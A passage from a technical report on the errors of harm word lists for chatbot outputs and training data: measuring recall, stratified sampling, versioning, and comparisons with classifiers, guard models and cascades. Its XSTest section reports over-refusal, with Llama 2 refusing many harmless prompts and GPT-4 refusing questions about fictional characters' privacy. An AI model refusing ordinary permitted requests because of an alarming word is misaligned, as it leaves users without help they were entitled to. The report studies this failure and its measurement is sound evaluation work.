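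An owner can accept more ambiguous entries if a language model then reads each match in context. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), GPT-5 had a precision of 100% on tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a cosmetics brand, and 83.3% on tweets containing "smack". *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) reports a precision of 96.2% for GPT-4 at separating coded uses of dog whistles from ordinary ones, with some loss of recall. This check removes many of the false positives that expansion adds. It cannot catch a harmful output that matches no entry, because the language model reads only the matches.

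## Measuring a list's errors and keeping it current

Counting a list's hits takes one search, but counting its errors takes people who read outputs. A basic test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the system in use, over a period long enough to include its usual mix of topics and languages. If the list already blocks answers, include the blocked ones.
2. Run the list and separate the hits from the non-hits.
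3. Label a random sample of the hits as harmful or harmless, which gives the precision.
4. Label a random sample of the non-hits, which gives an estimate of the misses. The labellers should see hits and non-hits mixed together, so that they don't know what the list decided.
5. Report the errors for each entry and each language as well as overall.

The fourth step takes the most work, because nearly all the outputs the list doesn't flag are harmless, and people have to read many of them to find a few misses.

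### Why labelling the hits can't give recall

Labelling only a list's hits is not enough to measure its recall. Suppose people label every hit and find 480 harmful outputs. The list's recall is 96% if it missed 20 others and 10% if it missed 4,320, but the labelled hits are the same in both cases.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a ten-keyword filter on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. Of the comments it flagged, 58% were toxic (its precision), but it caught only 33% of all the toxic comments (its recall). Its accuracy, the share of all comments it classified correctly, was still nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless and it left most of those alone. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their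 automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall, since a platform could otherwise report high accuracy for a filter that misses most toxic comments.

Comparing a list with a second detector doesn't replace reading text that neither flagged, because detectors tend to miss the same things, such as implied hate. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* compared its combined system of word list and classifier with a commercial service on 76,378 unlabelled tweets. The system flagged 663 tweets and the service flagged 678, with 598 in common. If every flag were correct and the two detectors' misses were independent, the total number of hateful tweets would be about 663 × 678 / 598, or 752, and the two together would have missed only nine. If they missed many of the same tweets, the real total could be far higher.

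### A worked estimate

Suppose a list flags 800 of 100,000 outputs, and 60% of the labelled hits are harmful. That implies 480 harmful hits. People also label 2,000 of the 99,200 non-hits and find six harmful ones:

estimated misses = 99,200 × 6 / 2,000 ≈ 298

estimated recall = 480 / (480 + 298) ≈ 62%

Another sample of 2,000 could easily have contained three or ten harmful outputs instead of six. An exact 95% interval for the share of non-hits that are harmful runs from 0.11% to 0.65%, which means about 109 to 647 misses. With precision held at 60%, recall could be from roughly 43% to 81%.

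Uncertainty about precision adds little uncertainty to the recall estimate. If the 60% precision figure came from 200 labelled hits, the true value could plausibly be from 53% to 67%, but that would move the recall estimate only between 59% and 64%. Extra labelling time should therefore go to the non-hits.

The normal approximation, the usual shortcut for such intervals, would give 47% to 89% here, and both ends are too high. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested several interval methods for document searches, where the same problem arises, and found that this approximation often performs poorly. The recall estimate can also be biased. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 documents sampled from each group, true recall is 25% but the average estimate is 31%.

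Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no misses. If 0.3% of non-hits are harmful, a team that labels 200 of them has a 55% chance of finding none and could report a recall of 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have a perverse incentive to label less. A report should always give the number of labelled non-hits and the interval.

### Sampling the likelier misses more heavily

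Random sampling requires people to label many more items when misses are rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that people must label 1,532 items to estimate a rate of 5.9% to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, 9,508 items for a rate of 1%, and 95,941 for a rate of 0.1%. The same formula gives about 31,900 items for the 0.3% rate in the example.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. A classifier scores the non-hits, and the team divides them into groups, or strata, by score. People then label a larger share of the group where misses are likelier. Here is a possible result with the same 2,000 labels:

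| Non-hits | Number | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest classifier scores | 9,200 | 500 | 16 | 294 |
| All others | 90,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 99,200 | 2,000 | 16 | 294 |

Estimated recall is again 62%. The method Webber recommends, which allows for undiscovered misses in the second group, gives a 95% range of about 48% to 71%. The same method gives 44% to 79% for the simple random sample, so stratification narrows the range by about a third without extra labelling.

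Each group needs its own estimate. Pooling the labels would give 16 harmful outputs in 2,000, which would imply about 794 misses and make recall appear to be 38%.

The best number of labels for a group, n, depends on the group's size, N, and on the share of its outputs that are harmful, p:

n ∝ N × √(p(1 − p))

Nobody knows p in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each group first. In their simulations, the best designs reduced labelling by up to half. On comments from six Reddit communities, the reduction ranged from 15% to 42%. A poor classifier makes the reduction smaller but doesn't bias the estimate, because it only sorts the outputs and people still decide which are harmful.

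### The human evaluation of Toxicity-200

Costa-jussà and colleagues checked the Toxicity-200 lists on machine translations. They had a model translate 472,991 English sentences built from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. For eight of these languages (counting the two Chinese scripts separately), a native-speaking linguist read every hit and decided whether the word was toxic in that sentence. Native speakers also read a sample of non-hits.

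| Language | Hits | False hits | Share of hits that were false | False hits per 100,000 translations | Missing word forms in sampled non-hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 of 271 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 of 279 |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 8 of 276 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% | 10 | 7 of 279 |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% | 66 | 0 of 255 |
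| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% | 90 | 0 of 273 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 | 59.2% | 6 | 0 of 280 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 2 of 280 |

The paper's "false positive rate" is actually the share of hits that were false. Ranking the lists by false hits per 100,000 translations gives a different order. The Simplified Chinese list has the highest share of false hits, but the Kinyarwanda list wrongly flagged about eleven times as many translations. The paper also counts five languages with a rate below 1%, including Traditional Chinese, whose list had no hits to check.

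The paper's "false negative rate" is even easier to misread, because it covers only missing forms of words already on the list, such as a plural. Costa-jussà and colleagues wanted to find these gaps and considered judging other words beyond the scope of their analysis, so they told the linguists to ignore any other toxic word in a non-hit, however offensive. The rates are all below 3%, but they don't show that the lists have high recall.

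The French rate of 2.9% is the share of sampled non-hits that were toxic, whereas recall is the share of toxic sentences that the list caught. If 2.9% of all the French non-hits had been toxic, the list would have missed about 13,700 toxic sentences and caught 897, for a recall of 6%. A rate below 3% is therefore compatible with very low recall, though 6% isn't a valid estimate of the list's recall, because the researchers deliberately sampled sentences that were more likely to produce toxic words.

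The high precision may not carry over to other text either. Each English description of a person appeared in about 780 sentences on average, so one bad translation could produce hundreds of hits. Translations of "queer" alone account for 218 of the correct hits in French. When the researchers ran the same eight lists on translations of more formal sentences, 32 of the 37 hits were false. In Kinyarwanda, 5.9% of the hits were false on the first set and 82.6% on the second. The researchers had also excluded two other languages because too many entries on those languages' lists depended on context.

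For a chatbot that answers in several languages, the list's owner needs a separate sample for each one. A random sample of all outputs would be mostly English, so a list for another language, such as Persian, could do badly without much effect on the average.

### Removing entries that do more harm than good

Per-entry results show which entries cause the false hits. Suppose people label all 800 hits from the worked example. An output can match several entries, so the useful numbers are the hits that would disappear if the owner deleted one entry and kept the rest:

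| Entry | Hits | Harmful hits lost by deleting it | False hits removed | Precision afterwards | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| track | 150 | 0 | 130 | 72% | 62% |
| password | 110 | 20 | 80 | 66% | 59% |
| lives at | 310 | 240 | 35 | 46% | 31% |

"Track" should be removed, since every harmful output it matches also matches another entry. "Password" is a harder decision. Four in five of the outputs that only it matches are harmless, so it may suit a list that flags outputs for review but not one that blocks them.

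Rare entries need more evidence. If an entry has three hits and all are false, its true precision could still be as high as 63%. With 30 false hits out of 30, the upper limit is under 10%. The owner can combine several months of labels for rare entries before deleting any.

Adding an exception is often easier than deleting an entry, and exceptions tend to accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied repositories of detection rules, the patterns that security teams use to spot attacks. The average number of exceptions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026. Teams typically added an exception about sixteen months after creating a rule, and then kept it. Harm lexicons may develop differently, but the incentives are similar, because users complain about false alarms and seldom about misses they can't see. Exceptions, like entries, should have review dates.

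### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For a word list, it consists of sentences with a known right answer, which a program runs through the list after every change to the entries or the matching rules. The most useful sentences come in pairs with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless:

| Should be a hit | Should not be a hit |
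|---|---|
| Marta Quill lives at 9 Tanner Row. | Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. |
| Here is his account password: heron-42. | Here is how to change your account password. |
| Secretly monitor her phone with this app. | It is illegal to secretly monitor her phone. |

A plain list will wrongly flag all three harmless sentences. The owner can mark these as known failures, so the test alerts them only when a result changes. Such a test would have caught the side effect of adding "never" as a negation trigger, which made the list miss "Never tell her about the hidden camera". Each new entry should come with at least one pair, and each serious error in use should become a new test.

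Another kind of pair tests new vocabulary. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) took 341 sentences from Reddit and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage of the same meaning. The replacement should not change the classification, but GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs. A word list would do the same whenever the replaced word was the only listed word in the sentence.

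Passing these tests is no evidence that a list has high recall, because whoever wrote the tests chose the sentences with the list in mind. A fixed test also goes out of date. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked 20 models on four fixed hate speech tests, including HateCheck, and on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Models that ranked highly on the fixed tests did not tend to rank highly on the yearly posts. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15, though with so few models none was clearly different from zero.

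### How quickly lists age

The best recent evidence on how quickly harmful terms change comes from the Chinese web. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, extracted frequent terms from a large web archive for each February from 2021 to 2026. Terms for pornography and online gambling changed more from year to year than ordinary terms, and few lasted the whole five years. The names of particular gambling sites appeared and disappeared, while generic words such as "casino" persisted. The researchers suggest that banned sites keep returning under new names.

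Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed keyword lists can quickly become stale. That seems right for a list of site names, since sites can reopen under new names, but less so for "lives at" or "phone number", which have meant the same thing for decades. Chatbots also don't have the renaming problem. Their wording probably changes most when a developer releases a new model, so it is better to repeat the test after each release than on a fixed schedule.

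Falling F1 scores can overstate how much hate speech detectors decay over time. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and most of the other models declined too. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute this to changing language. But the share of hateful posts also fell from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of a model that labelled everything as harmless, and a lower base rate reduces precision and therefore F1. The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. It therefore got somewhat worse, but much less than the drop in F1 suggests.

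Updating a list can also add false hits, because some everyday words become insults without losing their harmless meaning. "Ratchet", for example, is both a tool and a misogynistic slur, so adding it to a list will also flag answers about tools. Franzese and colleagues found 19 such words among 21,263 entries on nine existing lists. Their filters were strict, so the real number is probably higher.

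### Versions and review dates

Every version of a list needs a number and a record of what changed, who changed it and why. The record should also cover changes to the matching rules, since a new way of handling hyphens can change the hits as much as a new entry can. Each logged hit should include the number of the version that produced it.

Suppose hits rise from 800 to 950 per 100,000 outputs in a month when the list's owner also added 20 entries. Running the old list on the new outputs shows how much of the rise comes from the added entries. If the old list produces 810 hits per 100,000, the new entries account for the other 140, and the model's behaviour has hardly changed. For the same reason, anyone tracking a model over several years should keep one frozen list for measurement and a regularly updated one for filtering.

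How often an entry is reviewed can depend on its likely lifetime. Slang and site names might need a review every three months, and ordinary phrases once a year. These intervals are guesses, and the official ones appear to be guesses too. China's GB/T 45654 recommends updating the test questions for a model's answers at least monthly, alongside the weekly keyword updates, but SAMR gives no evidence for either interval. The standard also requires providers to have a mechanism for repeating their safety assessment after important model updates, which is easier to justify.

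### Whether to publish the list

Publishing a list lets outsiders find errors its owner missed. Native speakers could check the Czech HurtLex, and researchers could measure what C4's blocklist removed, because both lists were public. GitHub scrambled Copilot's list, which delayed this scrutiny but didn't prevent it. Meta released Toxicity-200 openly with *No Language Left Behind*, although Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse such lists.

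Sharing a list can also spread the work of maintaining it. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), moderators of independent social networks wanted to share and synchronise their lists of blocked servers, and one proposed a public list of suspected servers where moderators could comment and vote. A word list could work the same way, with speakers of each language commenting on its entries.

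The main objection to publishing a list is that people can learn from it which words to avoid. This matters most if the list is the only safeguard, and least if it just selects outputs for a second check. Keeping the list secret gives limited protection, because users can often work out a blocked word by trial and error, as they did with the names that ChatGPT wouldn't write.

Privacy lists can be published only in part. A list of customers' account numbers, or of people who have asked a company to block their names, is itself personal data, and publishing it would expose the people it is meant to protect. The owner can keep those entries private and still publish the general phrases, the definition of each category, and the measured precision and recall with their ranges.

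## Error patterns compared with trained classifiers, and combining the two

Trained classifiers usually find more harm than a word list does, but they make some of the same mistakes, and those mistakes can be harder to trace. Developers can also combine the two, most efficiently by running the classifier only on outputs that the list flags. This saves a lot of computing, but the classifier is never run on the harmful outputs that the list missed.

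### Lists and trained detectors on the same text

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, ran four detectors on 652 conversations, half of them harmful, from ProsocialDialog, a dataset of conversations between users and AI assistants. The first detector was a keyword filter that looked for words such as "suicide", "kill" and "abuse", and the second was Llama Guard 3, a guard model. The other two, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails framework and the researchers' own system, Lattice, used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Lattice writes and revises its rules using labelled examples.

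| Detector | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 95% | 32% | 1.7% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 50% | 1.0% | 33% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 82% | 93% | 20% | 4% |
| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 10% | 8% |

The precision and recall figures are published, and the last two columns are derived from them. Llama Guard found about 163 of the 326 harmful conversations, while the keyword filter found about 104. The filter wrongly flagged only five or six conversations and Llama Guard about three, so their false positive rates are too close to rank. The two judges found nearly all the harmful conversations but raised many more false alarms. If one conversation in 100 were harmful, more than nine in ten of the judges' flags would be wrong.

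Lattice had an advantage because it had learned its rules from 100 other conversations in the same part of the dataset. Llama Guard may have had a disadvantage because its categories come from Meta's usage policy, which may not cover sensitivity between people, the main thing this part of the dataset tests.

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) made a larger comparison using short speech recordings in 30 languages, which native speakers labeled as toxic or not. The researchers transcribed the recordings with speech recognition software, then checked the text with ETOX, which searches for Toxicity-200 entries, and with their own classifier, also called MuTox. They set the classifier's threshold so that its precision was at least 30% in nearly every language, and higher where ETOX's precision exceeded 30%.

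| Language | ETOX precision | ETOX recall | MuTox recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43% | 36% | 99% |
| English | 40% | 31% | 67% |
| Finnish | 17% | 89% | 94% |
| Western Persian | 7% | 68% | 36% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Urdu | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Average of 30 languages | 17% | 35% | 58% |

MuTox's average recall was 23 percentage points higher than ETOX's, and its precision was also higher. ETOX had better recall in Persian, but about 13 of every 14 Persian sentences it flagged were harmless. MuTox might have caught just as many toxic sentences if the researchers had accepted as many false alarms from it.

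The test probably overstated ETOX's performance, because the researchers had used ETOX to help choose which recordings to label for 28 of the languages, so toxic sentences that contained a listed word were over-represented. On the other hand, choosing a threshold that gives a particular precision is easier with labelled test data than in use. Some results for single languages are also uncertain. The Bengali test set, for instance, had only 38 toxic sentences.

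A version of MuTox trained only on English and Spanish had an average recall of 42% in the other languages. Adding about 1,200 to 1,500 labelled recordings in each language, 39 to 363 of them toxic, raised this to about 58%. This weakens the case for relying on a list where no classifier exists, since a few speakers could label that many sentences within days.

ETOX's recall was above 80% for profanity but much lower for hate speech and threats of violence. Similarly, the list in Luo's privacy comparison was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed half of the violations.

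### HateCheck and classifiers that react to words

A trained classifier can learn to treat a word as a sign of harm regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test sentences to look for this mistake. They interviewed 21 people from organisations that work on online hate, then chose 29 kinds of sentence that a detector should be able to handle. Many of the harmless sentences are close copies of hateful ones.

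They tested two versions of BERT trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the share of sentences that each one classified correctly.

| Kind of sentence | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
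| Reclaimed slur | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Implied hate | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% | 0% |

SiftNinja did well on negation and quotation only because it flagged very few sentences of any kind, including just 9% of the hateful ones. The other three classifiers had learned that swearing is often harmless, but not that "no" or quotation marks can reverse a sentence's meaning. They did far worse than random guessing on sentences that negated a hateful statement.

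A list containing every slur in the test would have caught all the hateful sentences with slurs, but it would also have wrongly flagged all the reclaimed uses. Perspective missed a third of the hateful sentences with slurs and still flagged most of the reclaimed uses. It was much better at detecting implied hate than a list could be.

These results are from December 2020 and January 2021, and Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then. They still show that a high overall score can hide a specific failure. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing the tests shows only that a classifier lacks those particular weaknesses.

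### XSTest and refusals set off by a word

Chatbots have made similar mistakes when deciding whether to answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst when the context made an alarming word safe. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it recognised the context but still declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". Much of the problem came from the instructions Meta supplied with the model. Full refusals fell to 14% without these instructions, which Meta later stopped recommending.

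GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless prompts, and nearly all of those were about the privacy of fictional characters. It refused 52% of the questions in that group, which included a request for James Bond's social security number. The request resembles a privacy violation, but answering it could not violate anyone's privacy because Bond is fictional.

XSTest also shows why lists of refusal phrases count refusals unreliably. GPT-4 nearly always used the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", so a list with one entry would have found most of its full refusals. The other models' refusals were longer and more varied. Some responses also refused and then answered. For example, Llama 2 objected to "killing time" at an airport before suggesting ways to pass the time. A phrase list would count that as a refusal. The researchers therefore labelled all the responses by hand,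 and two people agreed on 94% to 98% of them, depending on the model.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses the XSTest prompts but notes that they may no longer be very difficult for the best models. A good XSTest score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reacting to single words.

### Guard models in 2026

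The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues suggests that guard models still have something in common with word lists. One of their two lists was the list of mostly sexual words that Google used to filter C4. Its agreement with the guard models MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of about 0.50 in both cases. Llama Guard agreed with those two models less than the word list did:

| Pair of detectors | Kappa |
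|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| C4 list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| C4 list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| C4 list and Llama Guard | 0.25 |

Agreement with a list means that the choice of guard model can matter as much as the choice between a guard model and a list. It doesn't prove that the guard model is matching words, since both may be right about the same pornographic sentences.

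The detectors also flagged sentences about some groups more often than others. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, and Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. The audit's other list, which contains slurs from Hatebase, flagged sentences about cisgender people slightly more often because it has no slurs for transgender people.

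These rates are hard to interpret because they cover only sentences that at least one list or classifier had flagged. For Central American people, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of these sentences and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. But the C4 list flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, so nearly all contained one of its words. The guard models may have flagged them for sexual content rather than for mentioning the region. Sexual content could also explain part of the gap for transgender people.

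Two students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one from a model's training data. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged and 88.5% of what the lists and classifiers flagged. These percentages are not false positive rates, because people may tolerate a sentence in training data that they wouldn't accept from a chatbot. The sample was also chosen to include many sentences on which the detectors disagreed.

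Of the sentences that neither the lists nor the classifiers flagged, the guard models labeled between 1.5% and 4.2% unsafe. About a third of Llama Guard's unsafe labels on these sentences were for privacy, which neither the lists nor the classifiers were designed to cover. Nobody checked how many of those labels were right.

### Kinds of error compared

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, asked nine small language models to judge whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic. The best, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, missed none of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. An older model, Llama 2 7B, also missed almost none of the toxic statements but flagged 46.4% of the harmless ones. The best result is suspiciously good, because even people disagreed with some of ToxiGen's toxic labels. The dataset has been public since 2022, so the models may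 have seen it in training.

The next table compares the detectors. Each cell includes the detector or test its figure comes from, because no single study covers all of these errors.

| Kind of error | Word list | Trained classifier | Guard model or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 24.8% of keyword hits in radiology reports were false | Perspective was wrong on 96.2% of negated hate | GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 of 97.4% on radiology reports |
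| Quotation | Flags every quoted entry | Perspective was wrong on 84.4% of quotations that condemned hate | No figure |
| Identity terms | C4 list flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones | Perspective was wrong on 15.9% of neutral mentions of a group | Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5% |
| Implied harm | Slurs and swear words miss about 94% or more of toxic ToxiGen statements | Perspective had an F1 of 55.2% on *Latent Hatred* | Llama 3.1 8B missed 0% of toxic ToxiGen statements |
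| New terms | Misses all of them until someone adds them | Perspective missed 94.1% of sentences with new Chinese slang | GPT-4o missed 44.2% and Gemini 3 Flash missed 8.2% |
| Unfamiliar languages | ETOX missed 100% of toxic Urdu sentences | MuTox missed 15% with no training in Urdu | A language model missed 41.8% of toxic comments in Balkan languages |
| Changes between runs | No change in five runs | Retraining Perspective cut the number of toxic prompts by 49% | NeMo Guardrails' precision varied by about 1 point in five runs |

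The list's results for quotation and new terms follow from the matching rule, so they need no test. The negation figures for lists and judges come from Weng and colleagues' medical reports, and the slang figures come from Cui and colleagues' test. Perspective's figures for negation, quotation and identity terms come from HateCheck. Differences within a row are only a rough guide, since the detectors were mostly tested on different text.

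Even so, some of the differences are too large for the choice of test to explain. A list cannot find implied harm or a term nobody has added, and good judges find most of both. The handling of negation has probably changed the most since 2020. Older classifiers handled it worse than a list with NegEx's rules would have, while current language models rarely get it wrong, at least in medical reports.

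The last row includes both variation between runs and changes to the underlying model. Broadhurst and colleagues ran the same detectors five times on the same conversations, and the rounded scores for the keyword filter and Llama Guard were identical each time. Perspective changed because its owner replaced the model. Judges can change for both reasons. Luo found that a single judge's verdicts depended on randomness in the model's word choice, and that combining several judges gave steadier results. Individual outputs can also switch from safe to unsafe while the total stays steady, so a developer who needs to explain a decision should save the verdict with the output.

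### When a classifier's errors are harder to correct

The owner of a list can trace each false hit to the entry that caused it. When Costa-jussà and colleagues did this for ETOX in English, they found that 110 entries had matched something and 59 of those had a precision above 40%. "Stupid" and "fool" produced many hits, most of them wrong. Matches on strong swear words were correct more than 80% of the time.

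A classifier gives a score but, unlike a list, doesn't show a matching entry. Software can estimate how much each word contributed to the score, but different methods give different answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a model related to BERT on 20,000 comments from news sites. It classified about 94% of the test comments correctly, but its precision and recall on toxic ones were both only about 62%. They applied two explanation methods to it. Shapley values, which divide credit for the score among the words, often put most of the weight on one word. In several false positives, this was a swear word or a political term. Integrated gradients, which add up the effect of gradually introducing the text, spread the weight over many words. For one harmless comment, the highest-ranked words included "away", "war" and "to", which wouldn't help a developer decide what to fix.

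Dhara and Sheth looked closely at only a few examples, so their study can't show how often a single word causes an error. Even when an explanation is correct, the owner has to retrain the classifier, which is more work than deleting an entry from a list. Retraining can also change verdicts on unrelated text. If another company hosts the model, the owner may only be able to report the error and wait.

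A classifier's false positives are therefore hardest to correct when they depend on a combination of words, or when the owner has no access to the model. Missed harm is often easier to correct with a classifier than with a list. No list entry would catch the output about Marta Quill's doorbell without flagging a lot of harmless text, but a classifier trained on a few hundred similar disclosures might learn to recognise them. Röttger and colleagues likewise suggest that more training examples of negation and quotation would have helped the models they tested.

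Some newer guard models can be corrected by editing text. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) trained models that check an output against user-written rules, and built a test set, DynaBench, for this task. Their models beat fixed-category guard models on standard safety categories and were competitive with much slower reasoning models on user-written rules. A developer could add a rule such as "fictional characters have no privacy to protect" in a minute but, as with a judge's rubric, would then have to check that it hadn't changed other verdicts.

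### A cascade for training data

The most accurate detectors tend to be slow. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) report in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that guard models that reason before classifying significantly outperform those that only classify, but take too long and generate too many tokens for services with heavy traffic. A cascade reduces computation by running a fast detector on every output and a slower one only on the outputs the first detector flags.

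O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a cascade to keep text about potentially dangerous biology out of a model's training data. They were filtering what the model read, not what it wrote, but the method is the same:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out technical terms from scientific papers on the subject. The main text says that it used a collection of 24,453 papers, while the appendix says 15,231.
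2. The same model checked whether each term was relevant on its own, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178 terms.
3. A program searched every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the training data.
4. A small classifier, ModernBERT, read the remaining documents and removed those that scored above a threshold.

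The list passed 91.58% of the documents for the main phase of training, so a classifier would have had to process only about one in twelve. In the shorter final phase, the list alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96% by clearing almost half of the flagged documents, or about 3.9 million. Running both stages on all the data took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

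The researchers trained models on differently filtered data, then tested what each model had learned. The biology score, where lower is better, is the average of two versions of a test on which guessing gives about 25%. The general score is the average of four ordinary tests.

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Risky biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
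| List | List | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List | List, then classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The classifier returned millions of documents to the training data with almost no increase in risky knowledge. The gains in general knowledge are less certain, because they come largely from one of the four tests and each row shows results from a single trained model.

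The classifier's threshold was very low, at 0.0105, so it could remove a document that it scored as probably harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have cut removals in the final phase from 4.96% to 2.02%. A low threshold is sensible for a second stage when misses are worse than false positives.

The list's measured recall was 98%, far higher than that of any harm lexicon in the earlier sections. However, the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, and technical papers almost always use technical terms. A second test added ordinary web pages, and recall was again 98%, but the list had already flagged all of those pages, so it could not have missed any. Adding 1,027 guaranteed hits to the first test would raise recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, the published figure for the second test. The list's recall on web pages that discuss the subject in plain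 language is therefore unknown.

Precision was 58% in the first test and 44% in the second, which is good enough for a first stage.

### Why the list limits a cascade's recall

In a cascade, the program flags an output only if both detectors flag it. Let r_L be the list's recall, and let s be the share of the list's correct hits that the classifier also flags. Then:

cascade recall = r_L × s

Since s can't be greater than 1, the cascade's recall can't be higher than the list's. If the list's recall is 32%, like that of the keyword filter in the ProsocialDialog test, the cascade's recall would be at most 32% even with a perfect classifier.

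The alternative is to run both detectors on everything and flag an output if either one does. If r_C is the classifier's recall, then:

either-detector recall = r_L + r_C − r_L × s

Flagging an output when either detector flags it gives recall at least as high as that of the better detector, but it also combines their false positives. The table applies both arrangements to the hypothetical list from the first section and an invented classifier. The classifier flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 198 of the harmless ones. The list also flags 54 of those harmful outputs and 27 of those harmless ones.

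| Arrangement | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Recall | Precision | Outputs the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 60 | 90 | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 80 | 198 | 80% | 29% | 10,000 |
| Cascade | 54 | 27 | 54% | 67% | 150 |
| Either detector | 86 | 261 | 86% | 25% | 9,850 |

The cascade has by far the best precision and runs the classifier on only 1.5% of the outputs, but it misses 26 harmful outputs that the classifier alone would have caught. If an output is flagged when either detector flags it, the classifier can skip the 150 outputs that the list has already flagged, but this saves little computation.

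These figures can only be found by running both detectors on the same labelled outputs. They can't be calculated from each detector's recall alone, because detectors tend to miss the same things. If the detectors' errors were independent, flagging on either would catch 92 of the harmful outputs. The real number is lower here, as it usually is.

Cascades suit large volumes of text where a miss does limited damage. In training data, for example, one missed document among hundreds of millions probably won't teach a model much. A missed output can do more harm, such as giving a stalker somebody's address. For a harm that severe, it is safer to run the classifier on every output, or at least on every output that contains a person's name.

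Adding broad entries to the first-stage list can raise the limit on recall while still saving computation. In the earlier example, adding "address" would raise the limit from 60% to 70%, and the classifier would still process fewer than 6% of the outputs. Another way to raise the limit is to replace the list with a fast classifier set to a low threshold, whose own recall then becomes the limit.

Another option is to send the classifier a random tenth of the outputs that the list passed. In the example, this would catch only two or three of the 26 outputs that the cascade loses. But the owner would see, week by week, what kind of harm the list was missing.

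### Signal words during generation

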